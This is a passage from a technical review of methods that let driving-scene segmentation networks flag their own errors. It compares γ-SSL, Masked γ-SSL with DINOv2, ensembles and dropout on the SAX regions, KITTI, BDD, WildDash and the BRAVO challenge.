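The horse in the ten-pixel example was not confidently mislabelled because its features were far from the car prototype and enough pixels elsewhere in the batch were inconsistent. If the pavement, gravel and heather had all been consistent, γ would have dropped to the lowest similarity in the batch, and the horse would have been classed as a car with certainty. The loss would then have pulled its features towards the car prototype, making the error harder to detect the next time.

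The opposite error occurs with thin and distant objects. The network may label a distant signpost correctly when it is enlarged but confuse it with the building behind it in the wider view. The signpost's pixels are then inconsistent even though one of the labels is correct. Cropping can also remove the surroundings that a correct label depends on. Grey paving could be road or pavement once the kerb is out of the frame, so its label may change even if it was correct in the wider view. These pixels raise γ for the whole batch, which makes the network needlessly uncertain about other pixels.

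When consistency between views is used to judge which labels are correct, its two kinds of error can cancel out in the average. Suppose the network labels 70% of pixels correctly. If a tenth of those labels change between views, 7% of all pixels are correct but inconsistent. If 23% of the wrong labels stay the same, about 7% of all pixels are wrong but consistent. The consistent share is then about 70%, the same as the accuracy, even though consistency is misleading for about 14% of the pixels.

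Williams and colleagues support the assumption mainly with the scores of the finished networks, and don't report how often a consistent pixel is correct. In one test that bears on the average, the γ set during training, without any labelled images from the target domain, detected errors almost as well as a threshold chosen using 20 labelled images. The shares therefore seem to end up close enough to be useful in the regions they tested.

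#### Stable labels and softmax confidence

More recent work on image classifiers gives reasons for caution about using agreement to detect errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight blur or a rotation of two degrees, and measured how often the predicted label stayed the same. They tested four pretrained convolutional networks on four datasets. This stability detected wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, which needs one forward pass instead of seven. When the networks were at least 90% confident, stability did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508.

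They also explain why. Let m be the gap between the two highest class scores, and let Δ be the list of changes in all the scores when the image changes. The label can only flip if

m ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

A single pass already gives the gap m, so stability can add information only if scores change by a different amount for wrong labels than for correct labels with the same gap. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar gaps and found almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.515. On familiar images, the labels that flip are mostly those with a small gap, which the confidence already shows.

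This doesn't refute γ-SSL, because γ-SSL uses agreement as a training signal and measures uncertainty by similarity to prototypes. It also trains on unfamiliar images, where confidence is less reliable. Kalita and Singh found that consistency helped on some images of this kind. A score combining stability with the change in confidence beat the gap m by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC on images with added noise, but was about 0.04 worse on blurred images. Across 19 kinds of image damage, consistency added most where the networks were most overconfident.

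But the benefit depended on training on examples of the shift. They trained a small model to combine consistency and confidence. Adding consistency raised its AUROC by 0.13 when it had labelled examples of the same noise, but by 0.009 when it had only clean images. That favours collecting footage from the roads where the car will drive, as the Oxford group does, although the group's footage is unlabelled, unlike the noisy images.

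#### Labels that are stable and wrong

In the most worrying result for γ-SSL, one network labelled only 63% of a set of retinal scans correctly, but its labels stayed the same under about 90% of the changes that had any effect on the image. If a γ-style threshold had set the share of scans marked certain to match that 90%, at least 27% of all scans would have been marked certain but labelled wrongly.

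Part of the cause was a change in how common the classes were. Drusen, small deposits under the retina, appeared in 8% of the training scans and 25% of the test scans. The network recognised drusen in 12% of the test scans that showed them, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable as its other labels. Correcting for the new class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency, averaged over all the networks tested on these scans.

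Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect with everyday photographs by removing 98% of the training images for two of ten classes. The network then recognised only 9% of test images from those classes, down from 77%, but the stability of its labels on them fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

Class frequencies also change between Cityscapes and the Oxford group's footage. Terrain is much more common in the New Forest than in a German city, so a network that rarely saw it in training could consistently mislabel it as something else. Street scenes differ from retinal scans in many ways, and the crops in γ-SSL alter an image far more than a slight blur does, so the size of the problem for γ-SSL is unknown. Stronger changes can also make the test worse. When Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six changes, the combined consistency score's AUROC for finding errors fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

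An object's background can also lead a network to predict the same wrong class in both views. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) trained segmentation networks to outline birds and classify them as landbirds or waterbirds. In one training set, each kind appeared in front of land and water equally often. In the other, 95% of the birds had the matching background. The test images were balanced in both cases.

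When trained on the biased set, one network labelled 12.6% of bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird, up from 5.7%. The share it missed altogether rose much less, from 2.6% to 4.0%, so most of the added errors came from confusing one kind of bird with another. Training included random crops and colour changes throughout, but they did not prevent this. A version that also replaced parts of the background during training still put 11.7% of bird pixels in the wrong class.

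Achara and colleagues measured how evenly each network divided its probability between the two kinds of bird, averaged over the pixels it labelled as bird. The wrong labels were concentrated in the images where the division was most even, so a threshold on confidence or similarity could catch some of the errors that two views agree on.

They did not test agreement between views, so it is unclear how often γ-SSL would miss such errors. A tight crop that removes the water from behind a landbird might change its label and reveal the mistake, but a crop that keeps the water would probably leave the label wrong.

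## What the footage adds in experiments

Williams and colleagues tested γ-SSL on the three SAX regions, KITTI and BDD. In the main experiments, every network learned its classes from labelled Cityscapes images. γ-SSL also trained on unlabelled footage from the region or dataset it would be tested on. For BDD, this footage contained 100,000 images, about as many as for each SAX region. For KITTI, it came from the raw recordings, excluding the drives that supplied the test images.

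The segmentation network was DeepLabV3+, a standard design, with a ResNet-18 encoder. Williams chose ResNet-18 because it is the smallest ResNet in common use.

The experiments compared the method with 13 baselines, each combining a network with an uncertainty measure such as ensembles, dropout, softmax confidence or feature distance. The team tried several dropout settings and kept the best, which favours the baselines. But none of the baselines trained on the footage, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data.

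These are the AUROC scores for misclassification detection:

| Test images | γ-SSL | γ-SSL, London footage first | Best rival | Best rival that needs one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.895 | – | 0.755 | 0.723 |
| New Forest | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.742 |
| Scotland | 0.776 | 0.859 | 0.735 | 0.676 |
| KITTI | 0.888 | – | 0.864 | 0.855 |
| BDD | 0.835 | – | 0.801 | 0.761 |

The best competing method in all five places was a form of Monte Carlo dropout. Given one correctly classified pixel and one misclassified pixel from London, dropout rates the correct one as more uncertain 24.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for γ-SSL.

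The lead is much smaller on KITTI and BDD. KITTI shows a German city by day, so there is little shift to learn about, and γ-SSL labels 82% of its pixels correctly. The BDD result is harder to explain, because γ-SSL labels more pixels correctly there than in the New Forest (68% against 60%) but has a lower AUROC. Williams and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is harder to learn on BDD because it is so varied. If they are right, mixed recordings from a fleet of cars may be harder to learn from than seven hours of footage from one region.

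The ensembles did surprisingly badly in the SAX regions. In London, an ensemble of five scored 0.630 and an ensemble of ten scored 0.603, both below the 0.723 of softmax confidence from a single network. Ensembling can work with this network, since the ensemble of five reached 0.845 on KITTI. But because the ensembles were so weak in the SAX regions, beating them there means little, and dropout is the more meaningful comparison.

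### Where the lead is smaller than it looks

γ-SSL does less well on AUPR. It leads in London, with 0.949 against 0.878, but four other methods beat it on KITTI by up to 0.006. In Scotland, without the London footage, it scores 0.726 against 0.744 for dropout.

There is also a trade-off in the New Forest. At the thresholds with the best F0.5 scores, γ-SSL reaches 0.855 and dropout 0.825, but γ-SSL gives accurate and certain labels to only 41% of pixels, compared with 52% for dropout. An engineer might reasonably prefer dropout there if the vehicle had enough computing power to run it. Training on London footage first removes the trade-off, raising F0.5 to 0.885 and the share of pixels with accurate and certain labels to 53%.

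In their abstract, Williams and colleagues report gains in Scotland of up to 10.7% in AUROC and 19.2% in AUPR. Both are relative gains over the next-best score, which comes from a different network for each metric. For AUROC it is the group's own simpler version, γ-SSL without the London footage (0.859/0.776 = 1.107), and for AUPR it is dropout (0.887/0.744 = 1.192). The AUROC gain over the best network from outside the group is larger, at 16.9%.

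### How much of the gain comes from the footage

The lead over the rivals does not measure the value of the footage, because γ-SSL also measures uncertainty differently. Two of the group's control experiments help to separate the effects. One is the network with prototypes that trained only on labelled images, described earlier. In the other, they ran the whole γ-SSL training but used Cityscapes images in place of the footage. These are the AUROC scores, with ordinary softmax confidence for comparison:

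| Training and uncertainty measure | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes labels, softmax confidence | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| Cityscapes labels, similarity to prototypes | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| γ-SSL with Cityscapes images instead of footage | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| γ-SSL with footage from the region | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |

Just under half of the improvement over softmax confidence comes from the prototypes, which need no unlabelled images. With prototypes, the network trained only on labelled images beats every competing method in London and ties with the best one in the New Forest.

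The rest of the improvement depends on the footage. Consistency training on Cityscapes images gave no benefit over the labels alone, and it made results worse in Scotland. Replacing those images with footage from each region raised AUROC by 0.10 to 0.11 in all three regions, and raised AUPR in Scotland from 0.455 to 0.726. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the footage itself matters.

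A weakness of the control is that it probably changes the number of images as well as their origin. Each region has about 100,000 unlabelled images, while Cityscapes has only 2,975 finely labelled training images. The video clips around those images contain about 89,000 frames, which would have been a closer match. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so using them might not have changed the result, but it would have ruled out quantity as the explanation.

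Training on the footage also makes the predicted labels more accurate. A network trained only on Cityscapes labelled 57% of pixels correctly in London, 54% in the New Forest and 39% in Scotland. γ-SSL labelled 70%, 60% and 43% correctly.

However, a network can learn to label images more accurately without getting better at flagging its errors. Without the certainty mask, the same footage had hardly improved AUROC. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a similar problem in UniMatchV2, another method that trains for consistent labels on unlabelled images. On Cityscapes scenes with added fog and rain, UniMatchV2 marked barely 60% of its errors as uncertain and was significantly less reliable than a network trained only on labelled images. In one example, both networks mislabelled a bus, but only the latter was highly uncertain about it.

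So the training method has to suit the footage. A fairer test of γ-SSL would also train the competing methods on the footage, for instance by training each ensemble member with domain adaptation before combining them. The group did not try this, and their closest comparison was the dropout version of γ-SSL, which did worse than the full method.

### Learning the regions in order

γ-SSL performed worst in Scotland. Its AUROC was 11.8% lower there than in the New Forest, while the methods based on dropout or ensembles lost 7.3% on average. A network trained only on German cities mislabels most of a Highland scene, so agreement between two views doesn't reliably indicate which labels are correct.

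To remedy this, the group trained the network on London footage first and then on Scottish footage. London looks more like Cityscapes than Scotland does, but both sets of footage come from the same recording set-up. The network can therefore adapt to the new camera before it trains on scenes with heather and gravel. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which examples become harder as training goes on. Training on London first raised the AUROC in Scotland from 0.776 to 0.859 and reduced the drop from the New Forest to 2.4%.

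This experiment both adds London footage to the Scottish footage and trains the network on the London footage first. The group reports no network trained on a mixture of the two from the start, so the order may matter less than the extra footage.

Another set of results suggests that the London footage did most of the work. To study thresholds, Williams and colleagues tested three of their networks in all three regions. The table combines those F0.5 scores with the ones from the main experiments:

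| Unlabelled footage used in training | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best rival) | 0.816 | 0.825 | 0.687 |
| London | 0.893 | 0.883 | 0.785 |
| New Forest | – | 0.855 | – |
| Scotland | – | – | 0.678 |
| London, then New Forest | 0.883 | 0.885 | 0.795 |
| London, then Scotland | 0.877 | 0.881 | 0.826 |

A network trained on London footage, with no Scottish images, scored 0.785 in Scotland, while one trained on seven hours of Scottish footage scored 0.678. London footage also beat local footage in the New Forest, by 0.883 to 0.855. Adding Scottish footage after London footage raised the score in Scotland by another 0.04, a useful gain but much smaller than the one from the London footage.

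The table suggests that developers should first film somewhere moderately different from their labelled images, then move on to the harder place. The earlier argument for uncurated footage was that they should film the roads where the vehicle will drive. F0.5 also depends on how accurate the labels are, so some of the difference may come from better labels rather than better warnings.

### Outside the region of the footage

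The table also suggests that, at least in these regions, a network does not become too specialised to its footage. In each region, the network whose final training footage came from there scores best, but its lead over the next-best network is only 0.010 in London and 0.002 in the New Forest, though 0.031 in Scotland. A vehicle that drives between these regions could probably use one network without losing much. The results do not include a London score for a network trained only on Scottish footage.

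Thresholds transfer between regions even better. The team took the threshold with the best F0.5 score in one region and used it in the other two. The largest loss was 0.175%, when they applied the London threshold in Scotland and the score fell from 0.7853 to 0.7839. This matters because a car cannot stop to have its threshold reset whenever it enters a new region.

Those thresholds came from labelled test images, which someone entering a new region would not have. The γ set during training needs no such images, and it did about as well as a threshold based on 20 of them. Thresholds based on very few labelled images gave erratic results over 100 random draws.

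All of the SAX footage comes from one project with one type of camera, so these tests are weak evidence of performance on a different vehicle. WildDash, which contains dashcam images from around the world, is a harder test. On it, γ-SSL trained on London and then Scottish footage scored an AUROC of 0.852 and an AUPR of 0.896. The best rival, an ensemble of five, scored 0.803 and 0.868. Seven hours of footage from each of two British regions therefore helped the network find its errors on roads that look very different from those in either region.

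Williams and colleagues also cite lower scores on WildDash than in the SAX regions as evidence that matching footage works best. AUROC is lower on WildDash, but the AUPR of 0.896 is slightly higher than the 0.887 in Scotland. The test images also differ in difficulty, so a lower score on WildDash would not show that the lack of matching footage caused it. The table above provides better evidence because it compares several networks on the same images, and it shows a much weaker effect.

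### When the labels are more varied

The group repeated the SAX experiments with labels from BDD instead of Cityscapes. BDD has 7,000 labelled training images, and they are much more varied than those of Cityscapes. Here are the AUROC scores, using the better version of γ-SSL in each region:

| Labels | Method | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Softmax confidence | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
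| Cityscapes | Best rival | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| Cityscapes | γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| BDD | Softmax confidence | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.810 |
| BDD | Best rival | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.866 |
| BDD | γ-SSL | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.855 |

Most of the other methods did much better with more varied labels. In Scotland, the ensemble of ten improved from 0.608 to 0.866, slightly above γ-SSL. Even plain softmax confidence reached 0.810 there, higher than γ-SSL scored with only Cityscapes labels and Scottish footage.

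γ-SSL leads the best rival by 0.11 to 0.14 with Cityscapes labels. With BDD labels, it leads by 0.055 in London and 0.028 in the New Forest, and trails by 0.011 in Scotland. The best γ-SSL scores hardly changed between the two sets of labels. Footage and varied labels may provide much the same benefit, so a developer who has one gains less from the other.

A gap of 0.011 is too small to show which method is better in Scotland. The group reports one score per method, and the three regions together have only a little over 700 test images. The ranking in Scotland also depends on the metric. With BDD labels, γ-SSL has the higher AUPR, at 0.900 against 0.885 for the best ensemble, but an ensemble has the higher detection accuracy, at 0.797 against 0.769.

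These results weaken the case for footage somewhat, because the large gains in the main experiments depend partly on using labels from Cityscapes, an unusually narrow source. A company that already has labelled images from many places should expect the smaller gains.

### Speed

Where an ensemble matches γ-SSL, it runs much more slowly. In the speed test described earlier, γ-SSL handled 183 images per second on the graphics processor, against 20 for dropout and 17 for the ensemble of ten that did best in Scotland.

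γ-SSL even came out slightly faster than the plain segmentation network. On a laptop processor the two were level, so the safest conclusion is that γ-SSL adds no noticeable delay. The extra work takes place during training.

If a car has time for only one pass, the fair comparison is with the methods in the last column of the first table. γ-SSL leads these by a larger margin, 0.14 to 0.18 in the SAX regions (with London footage first in Scotland). It also keeps its lead when the labels are changed to BDD. In Scotland, it then scores 0.855, compared with 0.810 for the best other single-pass method.

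### Evidence from other groups

Nobody outside Oxford appears to have published a replication. The group that designed γ-SSL also chose and labelled the SAX test images, ran the competing methods and selected their settings. KITTI, BDD and WildDash are independent test sets, and γ-SSL's lead is smaller on all three than in the SAX regions. The smaller shift on KITTI and the lack of matching footage for WildDash could explain this, but the difference is still a reason to want an outside test.

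Such a test should be feasible, because Williams and colleagues have published their code and the SAX labels are public. Smith and Ferrie's broad comparison does not fill the gap, because it varies how a trained network makes its predictions, whereas γ-SSL changes the training. The main later comparison comes from the group that developed γ-SSL. *Masked γ-SSL* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2024) uses the SAX images to test a successor that starts from a general-purpose pretrained encoder.

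### The missing comparison with ImageNet

No experiment in the paper or the thesis trains the same method separately on footage and on ImageNet to see which gives better uncertainty estimates.

The nearest thing is a comparison between two chapters of the thesis, which use the same Cityscapes labels, the same test images and the same small ResNet-18. These are the best AUROC scores from each:

| Training | London | New Forest | Scotland | WildDash |
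|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet as unknowns, best version | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.760 | 0.799 |
| γ-SSL, footage from one region | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 | – |
| γ-SSL, London footage first | – | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.852 |

Training on driving footage seems to give clearly better results in London and the New Forest. In Scotland, γ-SSL has a large lead only when it uses the London footage. Without it, the best ImageNet network has a higher AUPR than γ-SSL (0.750 against 0.726).

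But the two chapters also differ in the loss, the number of unlabelled images and, for most of the ImageNet networks, the way they measure uncertainty. The uncertainty measure alone could explain much of the advantage. Similarity to prototypes gave an AUROC of 0.803 in London with no unlabelled images, compared with 0.790 for the best ImageNet network. The table therefore can't show how much of the advantage comes from the footage.

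A direct test would be to train γ-SSL on 100,000 ImageNet photographs instead of the footage and keep everything else the same. This would probably not be hard to do.

Until somebody runs that experiment, the claim that driving footage beats ImageNet rests on indirect evidence. The Cityscapes control shows that the unlabelled images must add new information. The cross-region results fit the group's idea that examples near the labelled data are more useful for training than distant ones, since footage from London helped more in Scotland than Scottish footage did. But both results compare one set of driving images with another.

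## Combining general image pretraining with driving footage

A developer can use both a general image collection and driving footage, because they can serve different purposes. *Fool Me Once* used ImageNet for examples of the unknown. In the last method of his thesis, Williams instead uses a general collection to train the encoder's features before training the network on any street labels. He then uses driving footage to adapt the network to estimate uncertainty on the road.

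General image pretraining is meant to supply features that a network may not learn from street labels, such as those that distinguish a horse from a car. An encoder pretrained on varied photographs probably has these features already.

### Where DINOv2's images come from

The encoder is DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023. It divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a feature vector for each patch, using information from all the other patches. Meta trained it without labels by having a "student" network match the outputs of a "teacher" network, whose parameters are a running average of the student's. Sometimes the two networks received different crops of the same photograph. At other times the student received the image with some patches hidden and had to predict the teacher's output for them.

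Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) built the 142-million-image training set for *DINOv2* using 1.2 billion web images and about two dozen existing datasets. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet turned every image into a feature vector, and the team kept web images whose vectors were close to those of the existing datasets. The resulting collection is curated, although software made the selection and nobody labelled the results.

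ImageNet still dominates it. Images from ImageNet, or retrieved because they resemble ImageNet images, make up 79% of the total.

Cityscapes was also among the datasets that guided the search. The team used its 2,975 training images to retrieve a million similar web images, and used KITTI to retrieve another million. They also added 1.4 million street images from Mapillary. These 3.4 million images are only about 2.4% of the collection, but they far outnumber the 100,000 that the Oxford group took from each region. So DINOv2 is already trained on street images before it is applied to Cityscapes, and is not a purely general encoder. The team did remove near-duplicates of the benchmarks' test images.

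It is less clear that curation helps segmentation. Oquab and colleagues trained one encoder on the selected images and another on 142 million random images from the same web pages. The first encoder did better on most tests, scoring 73.9% against 59.4% at classifying a set of difficult photographs. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset of everyday scenes, the encoder trained on random images did slightly better, with an mIoU of 48.5 against 47.7, even though ADE20K was one of the datasets used to guide the selection. The difference is small and comes from one segmentation test. Random web images are also far more varied than seven hours of driving, so the result is weak evidence about uncurated footage.

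### Masked γ-SSL step by step

Williams and colleagues attach a Mask2Former decoder to the DINOv2 encoder and train the whole network on Cityscapes labels. They then freeze this network and use it only as a reference.

When the network trains on Cityscapes, it gets good at German streets but loses some of the generality of its pretraining. The network that will run in the car therefore starts from the original DINOv2 encoder and a new decoder, and trains on the Cityscapes labels and unlabelled footage at the same time.

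The frozen network labels each unlabelled image whole. The new network labels it twice, once whole and once with about half of its patches hidden. A pixel is consistent if the new network's label for it in the masked image matches the frozen network's label for it in the whole image. As in γ-SSL, consistency is a proxy for correctness, and the threshold γ is set so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of consistent ones. Unlike γ-SSL, this method has no prototypes, and a pixel's certainty is the new network's highest softmax probability for it in the whole image.

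The loss is the consistency loss from γ-SSL, which covers only the pixels judged to be certain. It compares the frozen network's probabilities for the whole image with the new network's probabilities for the masked image. Before comparing them, the method squares the frozen network's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so 80% and 20% become about 94% and 6%. This pushes the certain pixels towards higher confidence and widens the gap between them and the uncertain ones.

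Freezing the reference network also removes the main way feature collapse can happen. If the new network labelled everything as road, its labels would differ from the frozen network's, and the loss would rise. The method therefore doesn't need the losses that γ-SSL uses to spread out features and prototypes.

The drawback is that training never corrects the frozen network's mistakes. If the frozen network labels a pony as a car and the new network learns to predict the same label, training increases confidence in the wrong label.

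Freezing the reference gave mixed results when the group tested it with New Forest footage and with cropping in place of masking. It raised AUPR in the New Forest from 0.932 to 0.975 but lowered AUPR on WildDash from 0.960 to 0.937.

### Why random patches suit street scenes

An ImageNet photograph usually has one main subject that fills much of the frame, whereas a street scene may contain both a car a few metres away and a traffic light so distant that it covers only a few patches. If the mask hides the whole traffic light, nothing left in the image shows that it was there, so a disagreement about its label is not evidence of what the network has learned. Agreement is too easy when the mask leaves only small gaps, because the network can fill them in from the surrounding patches.

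Williams and colleagues hide each patch independently with a probability of 0.5, so an object that covers n patches disappears completely with a probability of 0.5ⁿ. That is about 6% for a traffic light that covers four patches and 0.1% for a sign that covers ten. A mask that hid half the image in one large block would cover the traffic light nearly half the time.

Large objects remain difficult enough because about half of a nearby car is hidden in an irregular pattern, and a hidden patch has all eight of its neighbours visible only about once in 256 cases. The same masking rule therefore works at very different scales without any information about where the objects are. Neither learning where to place the mask nor masking only uncertain regions did better.

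### What the footage adds to a good encoder

The main comparison uses AUPR for misclassification detection. All the networks in this table start from DINOv2 and learn their classes from Cityscapes:

| Training | London | New Forest | Scotland | BDD | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, whole network fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.861 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Labels only, encoder left frozen | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.931 | 0.970 | 0.961 |
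| Ensemble of 5 | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.948 |
| Masked γ-SSL, footage from the test domain | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.972 | – |
| Masked γ-SSL, BDD footage | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.967 |

On Scottish roads, freezing the pretrained encoder raises AUPR from 0.861 to 0.931. This matches an ensemble of five networks but needs only one forward pass. Freezing closes about 70% of the gap between the fully fine-tuned network and the one trained on Scottish footage. On WildDash, it closes almost 90% of the gap to the best footage-trained network. On the familiar streets of Cityscapes, AUPR falls only slightly, from 0.982 to 0.975.

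Compared with the fully fine-tuned network, footage helps most in Scotland, where the shift is largest. The gain is 0.099 there and at most 0.054 elsewhere. Compared with the network with a frozen encoder, the gain is no larger in Scotland than in London (0.029 in both), although London is the closest of the three SAX regions to Cityscapes. Footage adds almost nothing on BDD, where the frozen encoder already reached 0.970.

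A network trained on New Forest footage scored almost as well in Scotland as one trained on Scottish footage (0.958 against 0.960). The Scottish footage produced more usable output, though, with 57% of pixels both accurate and certain, compared with 52% for the New Forest footage. On WildDash, both networks scored slightly below the frozen encoder, so rural British footage gave no advantage on dashcam images from around the world.

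Better pretraining improved AUPR about as much as adding driving footage did. The group repeated some of the experiments with DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, which learned from ImageNet alone. With a frozen DINO encoder, AUPR in Scotland was 0.889, and Scottish footage raised it to 0.920. DINOv2 without footage scored higher, at 0.931. The footage still added about 0.03 with either encoder, so in this test it remained useful even with the stronger one.

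Some of these gains may come from more accurate labels, since AUPR rises with the share of correctly labelled pixels, and the group does not report AUROC for these networks. There is also no version of Masked γ-SSL trained on Cityscapes images instead of the footage, the control that gave the best evidence for footage in the γ-SSL experiments. The gain over the frozen encoder therefore reflects the combined effect of the training procedure and the footage.

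### Masking against cropping

γ-SSL reached an AUPR of 0.887 in Scotland with London footage first, but most of the difference between that score and 0.960 could come from the network. γ-SSL used a small ResNet-18, and the frozen DINOv2 encoder beats it without any footage.

A fairer comparison keeps the DINOv2 network and the frozen reference but replaces masking with the crops and colour changes of γ-SSL. With training on New Forest footage, masking scored 0.985 in the New Forest, compared with 0.975 for cropping. In Scotland, the scores were 0.958 and 0.936.

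Masking also needs less tuning. When the group changed the share of hidden patches from 50% to 25% and to 75%, the F0.5 score in the New Forest stayed between 0.945 and 0.951. For cropping, they tried weaker colour changes in one run and different crop sizes in another, and the score varied from 0.891 to 0.926. Each method had only two extra runs, and a change in crop size can't be compared directly with a change in the share of hidden patches. Still, 25% to 75% is a wide range, and needing less tuning matters because a developer without labelled images from a new region has no good way to tune a method there.

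### The BRAVO contest

The 2024 BRAVO Challenge, a contest in reliable street segmentation run by the French company Valeo's research lab, provided an independent test of large encoders. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly 100 entries. In the main track, teams could train only on Cityscapes. The organisers tested the networks on real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, on real photographs of strange objects, and on Cityscapes images with added raindrops, lens flare, objects or backgrounds.

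The final score is the harmonic mean of segmentation accuracy, the quality of the confidence scores and the detection of unknown objects, so a poor result on any of them lowers it sharply.

Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, won by attaching a single linear layer to DINOv2 and fine-tuning the whole network. They changed the encoder ten times more slowly than the rest, which may have preserved more of its pretraining. They scored 77.9, against 61.2 for the next team in the official table. (Their own report lists another rival entry at 67.8.)

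They also entered two small networks of the same size, one starting from DINOv2 and one from an encoder trained on ImageNet. The DINOv2 network scored 69.9 and the other 54.1. Much of the gap came from unknown objects. DINOv2 and the ImageNet encoder were trained with different methods as well as different images, so the images may not explain all of the gap.

Larger encoders mostly improved the labels. From the smallest DINOv2 to the largest, mIoU rose from 66.5 to 77.6, but AUROC for misclassification detection rose only from 91.8 to 92.3 (out of 100). This is useful for cars with limited hardware, because the smallest encoder ranks its errors almost as well as the one with 1.1 billion parameters. It also suggests that making encoders bigger won't solve the ranking problem.

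Kerssies and colleagues observed that more accurate networks seemed worse at identifying their own errors, as measured by AUPR with errors as the positive class. They suggested that this might be because more accurate networks make fewer errors. The nearly constant AUROC supports that explanation, since AUROC does not depend on how common errors are.

The decoder mattered more than the network's size. With Mask2Former in place of the linear layer, the largest network had the best mIoU (78.2) and was the best at finding unknown objects, but its AUROC for misclassification detection dropped to 87.9. Masked γ-SSL also uses a Mask2Former decoder, so its extra training may partly be correcting a weakness that a linear layer does not have. Training Masked γ-SSL with a linear decoder would test this.

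BRAVO also had a track that let teams train on several labelled datasets, but its winner scored only 62.6. The organisers found this surprising, but different teams entered different networks, so the result is weak evidence against training on varied labels. Four of the six test sets are altered Cityscapes images, which favours networks trained on Cityscapes and does little to test performance in unfamiliar places.

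Later work has not fully confirmed the advantage of DINOv2. Smith and Ferrie, who also took part in BRAVO, found in 2026 that it did not consistently outperform the other encoders and was not especially robust to distribution shift. However, they had difficulty training it, and they used Mask2Former throughout.

### DINOv3 and other new encoders

Meta's next encoder, described in *DINOv3*, has 6.7 billion parameters, and Meta has also distilled it into smaller versions. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) grouped 17 billion public Instagram images into clusters and sampled the clusters evenly to get 1.7 billion. They added images retrieved because they resembled those in existing datasets, as well as unfiltered ImageNet and Mapillary street images. Training on this mixture gave better results than training on a random sample of the Instagram images on all five tests of image recognition and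 retrieval. None of these tests measured segmentation, so they don't show whether curation improves it.

One finding is directly relevant to labelling pixels. As training went on, the encoder kept improving at classifying whole images, but its segmentation scores began to fall after about 200,000 steps. Features of unrelated patches had become too similar. Siméoni and colleagues added a loss that compares the network with an earlier version of itself:

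L_Gram = ‖X Xᵀ − Y Yᵀ‖²

Each row of X is the feature vector of one patch, scaled to length 1, and Y holds the earlier network's vectors for the same patches. The products contain the similarity of every pair of patches. The features can therefore keep changing, as long as patches that were distinct stay distinct. With this loss, segmentation scores recovered within 10,000 steps.

A much larger image collection may not be necessary. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) presents LingBot-Vision, an encoder trained on 161 million images, about a tenth as many as DINOv3. It reports that the encoder matches or beats DINOv2 and DINOv3 on tasks that need an output for every pixel, and attributes this to the training objective rather than the data.

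### Adding "horse" to the list

Open-vocabulary segmentation works without a fixed list of classes. Its encoders learn to give a picture and a matching description similar feature vectors. To label a pixel, the network compares the pixel's vector with the vectors of the class names the user typed in, so an engineer can add a class such as "horse" without labelling any horses.

*dinov3.seg* (2026) builds such a system on a version of DINOv3 aligned with text. It has the best average mIoU across five standard benchmarks in a comparison that includes SAM 3. The benchmarks contain everyday scenes, and some test few or no classes that were absent from training. One has only 3 such classes out of 59, and another has none out of 20.

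This makes it possible to label the horse on the road correctly, whereas before, the best available outcome was a wrong label with a warning. But someone still has to put the right word on the list. If the list has no entry for a fallen wardrobe, the network will assign the closest label, just as a network with 19 classes does. A longer list also doesn't settle whether a gravel track counts as road. The network therefore still needs an estimate of which labels are unreliable.

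A general encoder can also help correct doubtful labels. In *Uncertainty-Gated Region-Level Retrieval for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a small network trained on Cityscapes labels several slightly altered copies of each image, and the regions where its predictions vary most are marked as doubtful. The system then uses DINOv2 features to look up similar regions in a memory of confidently labelled ones, and refines the labels without retraining. This improves accuracy and calibration under distribution shift. But the system treats the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in every image as doubtful, however easy or hard the scene is. It also relies on the small network's predictions varying where they are wrong.

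### Whether unlabelled footage still helps

Most of the recent evidence on target footage concerns accuracy. Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that domain adaptation and large pretrained encoders work well together. At equal model size, the combination beat the best earlier adaptation method by 1.2 mIoU in the target domain and 6.1 on other unfamiliar data. This comparison measures what the encoder adds to adaptation, so a developer who already has the encoder still needs to know how much the footage would help.

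Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, tested this with a DINOv2 encoder. Cityscapes was the target here, and the labels came from other datasets:

| Labelled images | mIoU without target footage | mIoU with target footage |
|---|---|---|
| One video game (GTA5) | 71.8 | 79.8 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| BDD | 77.7 | 80.3 |
| BDD, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 |

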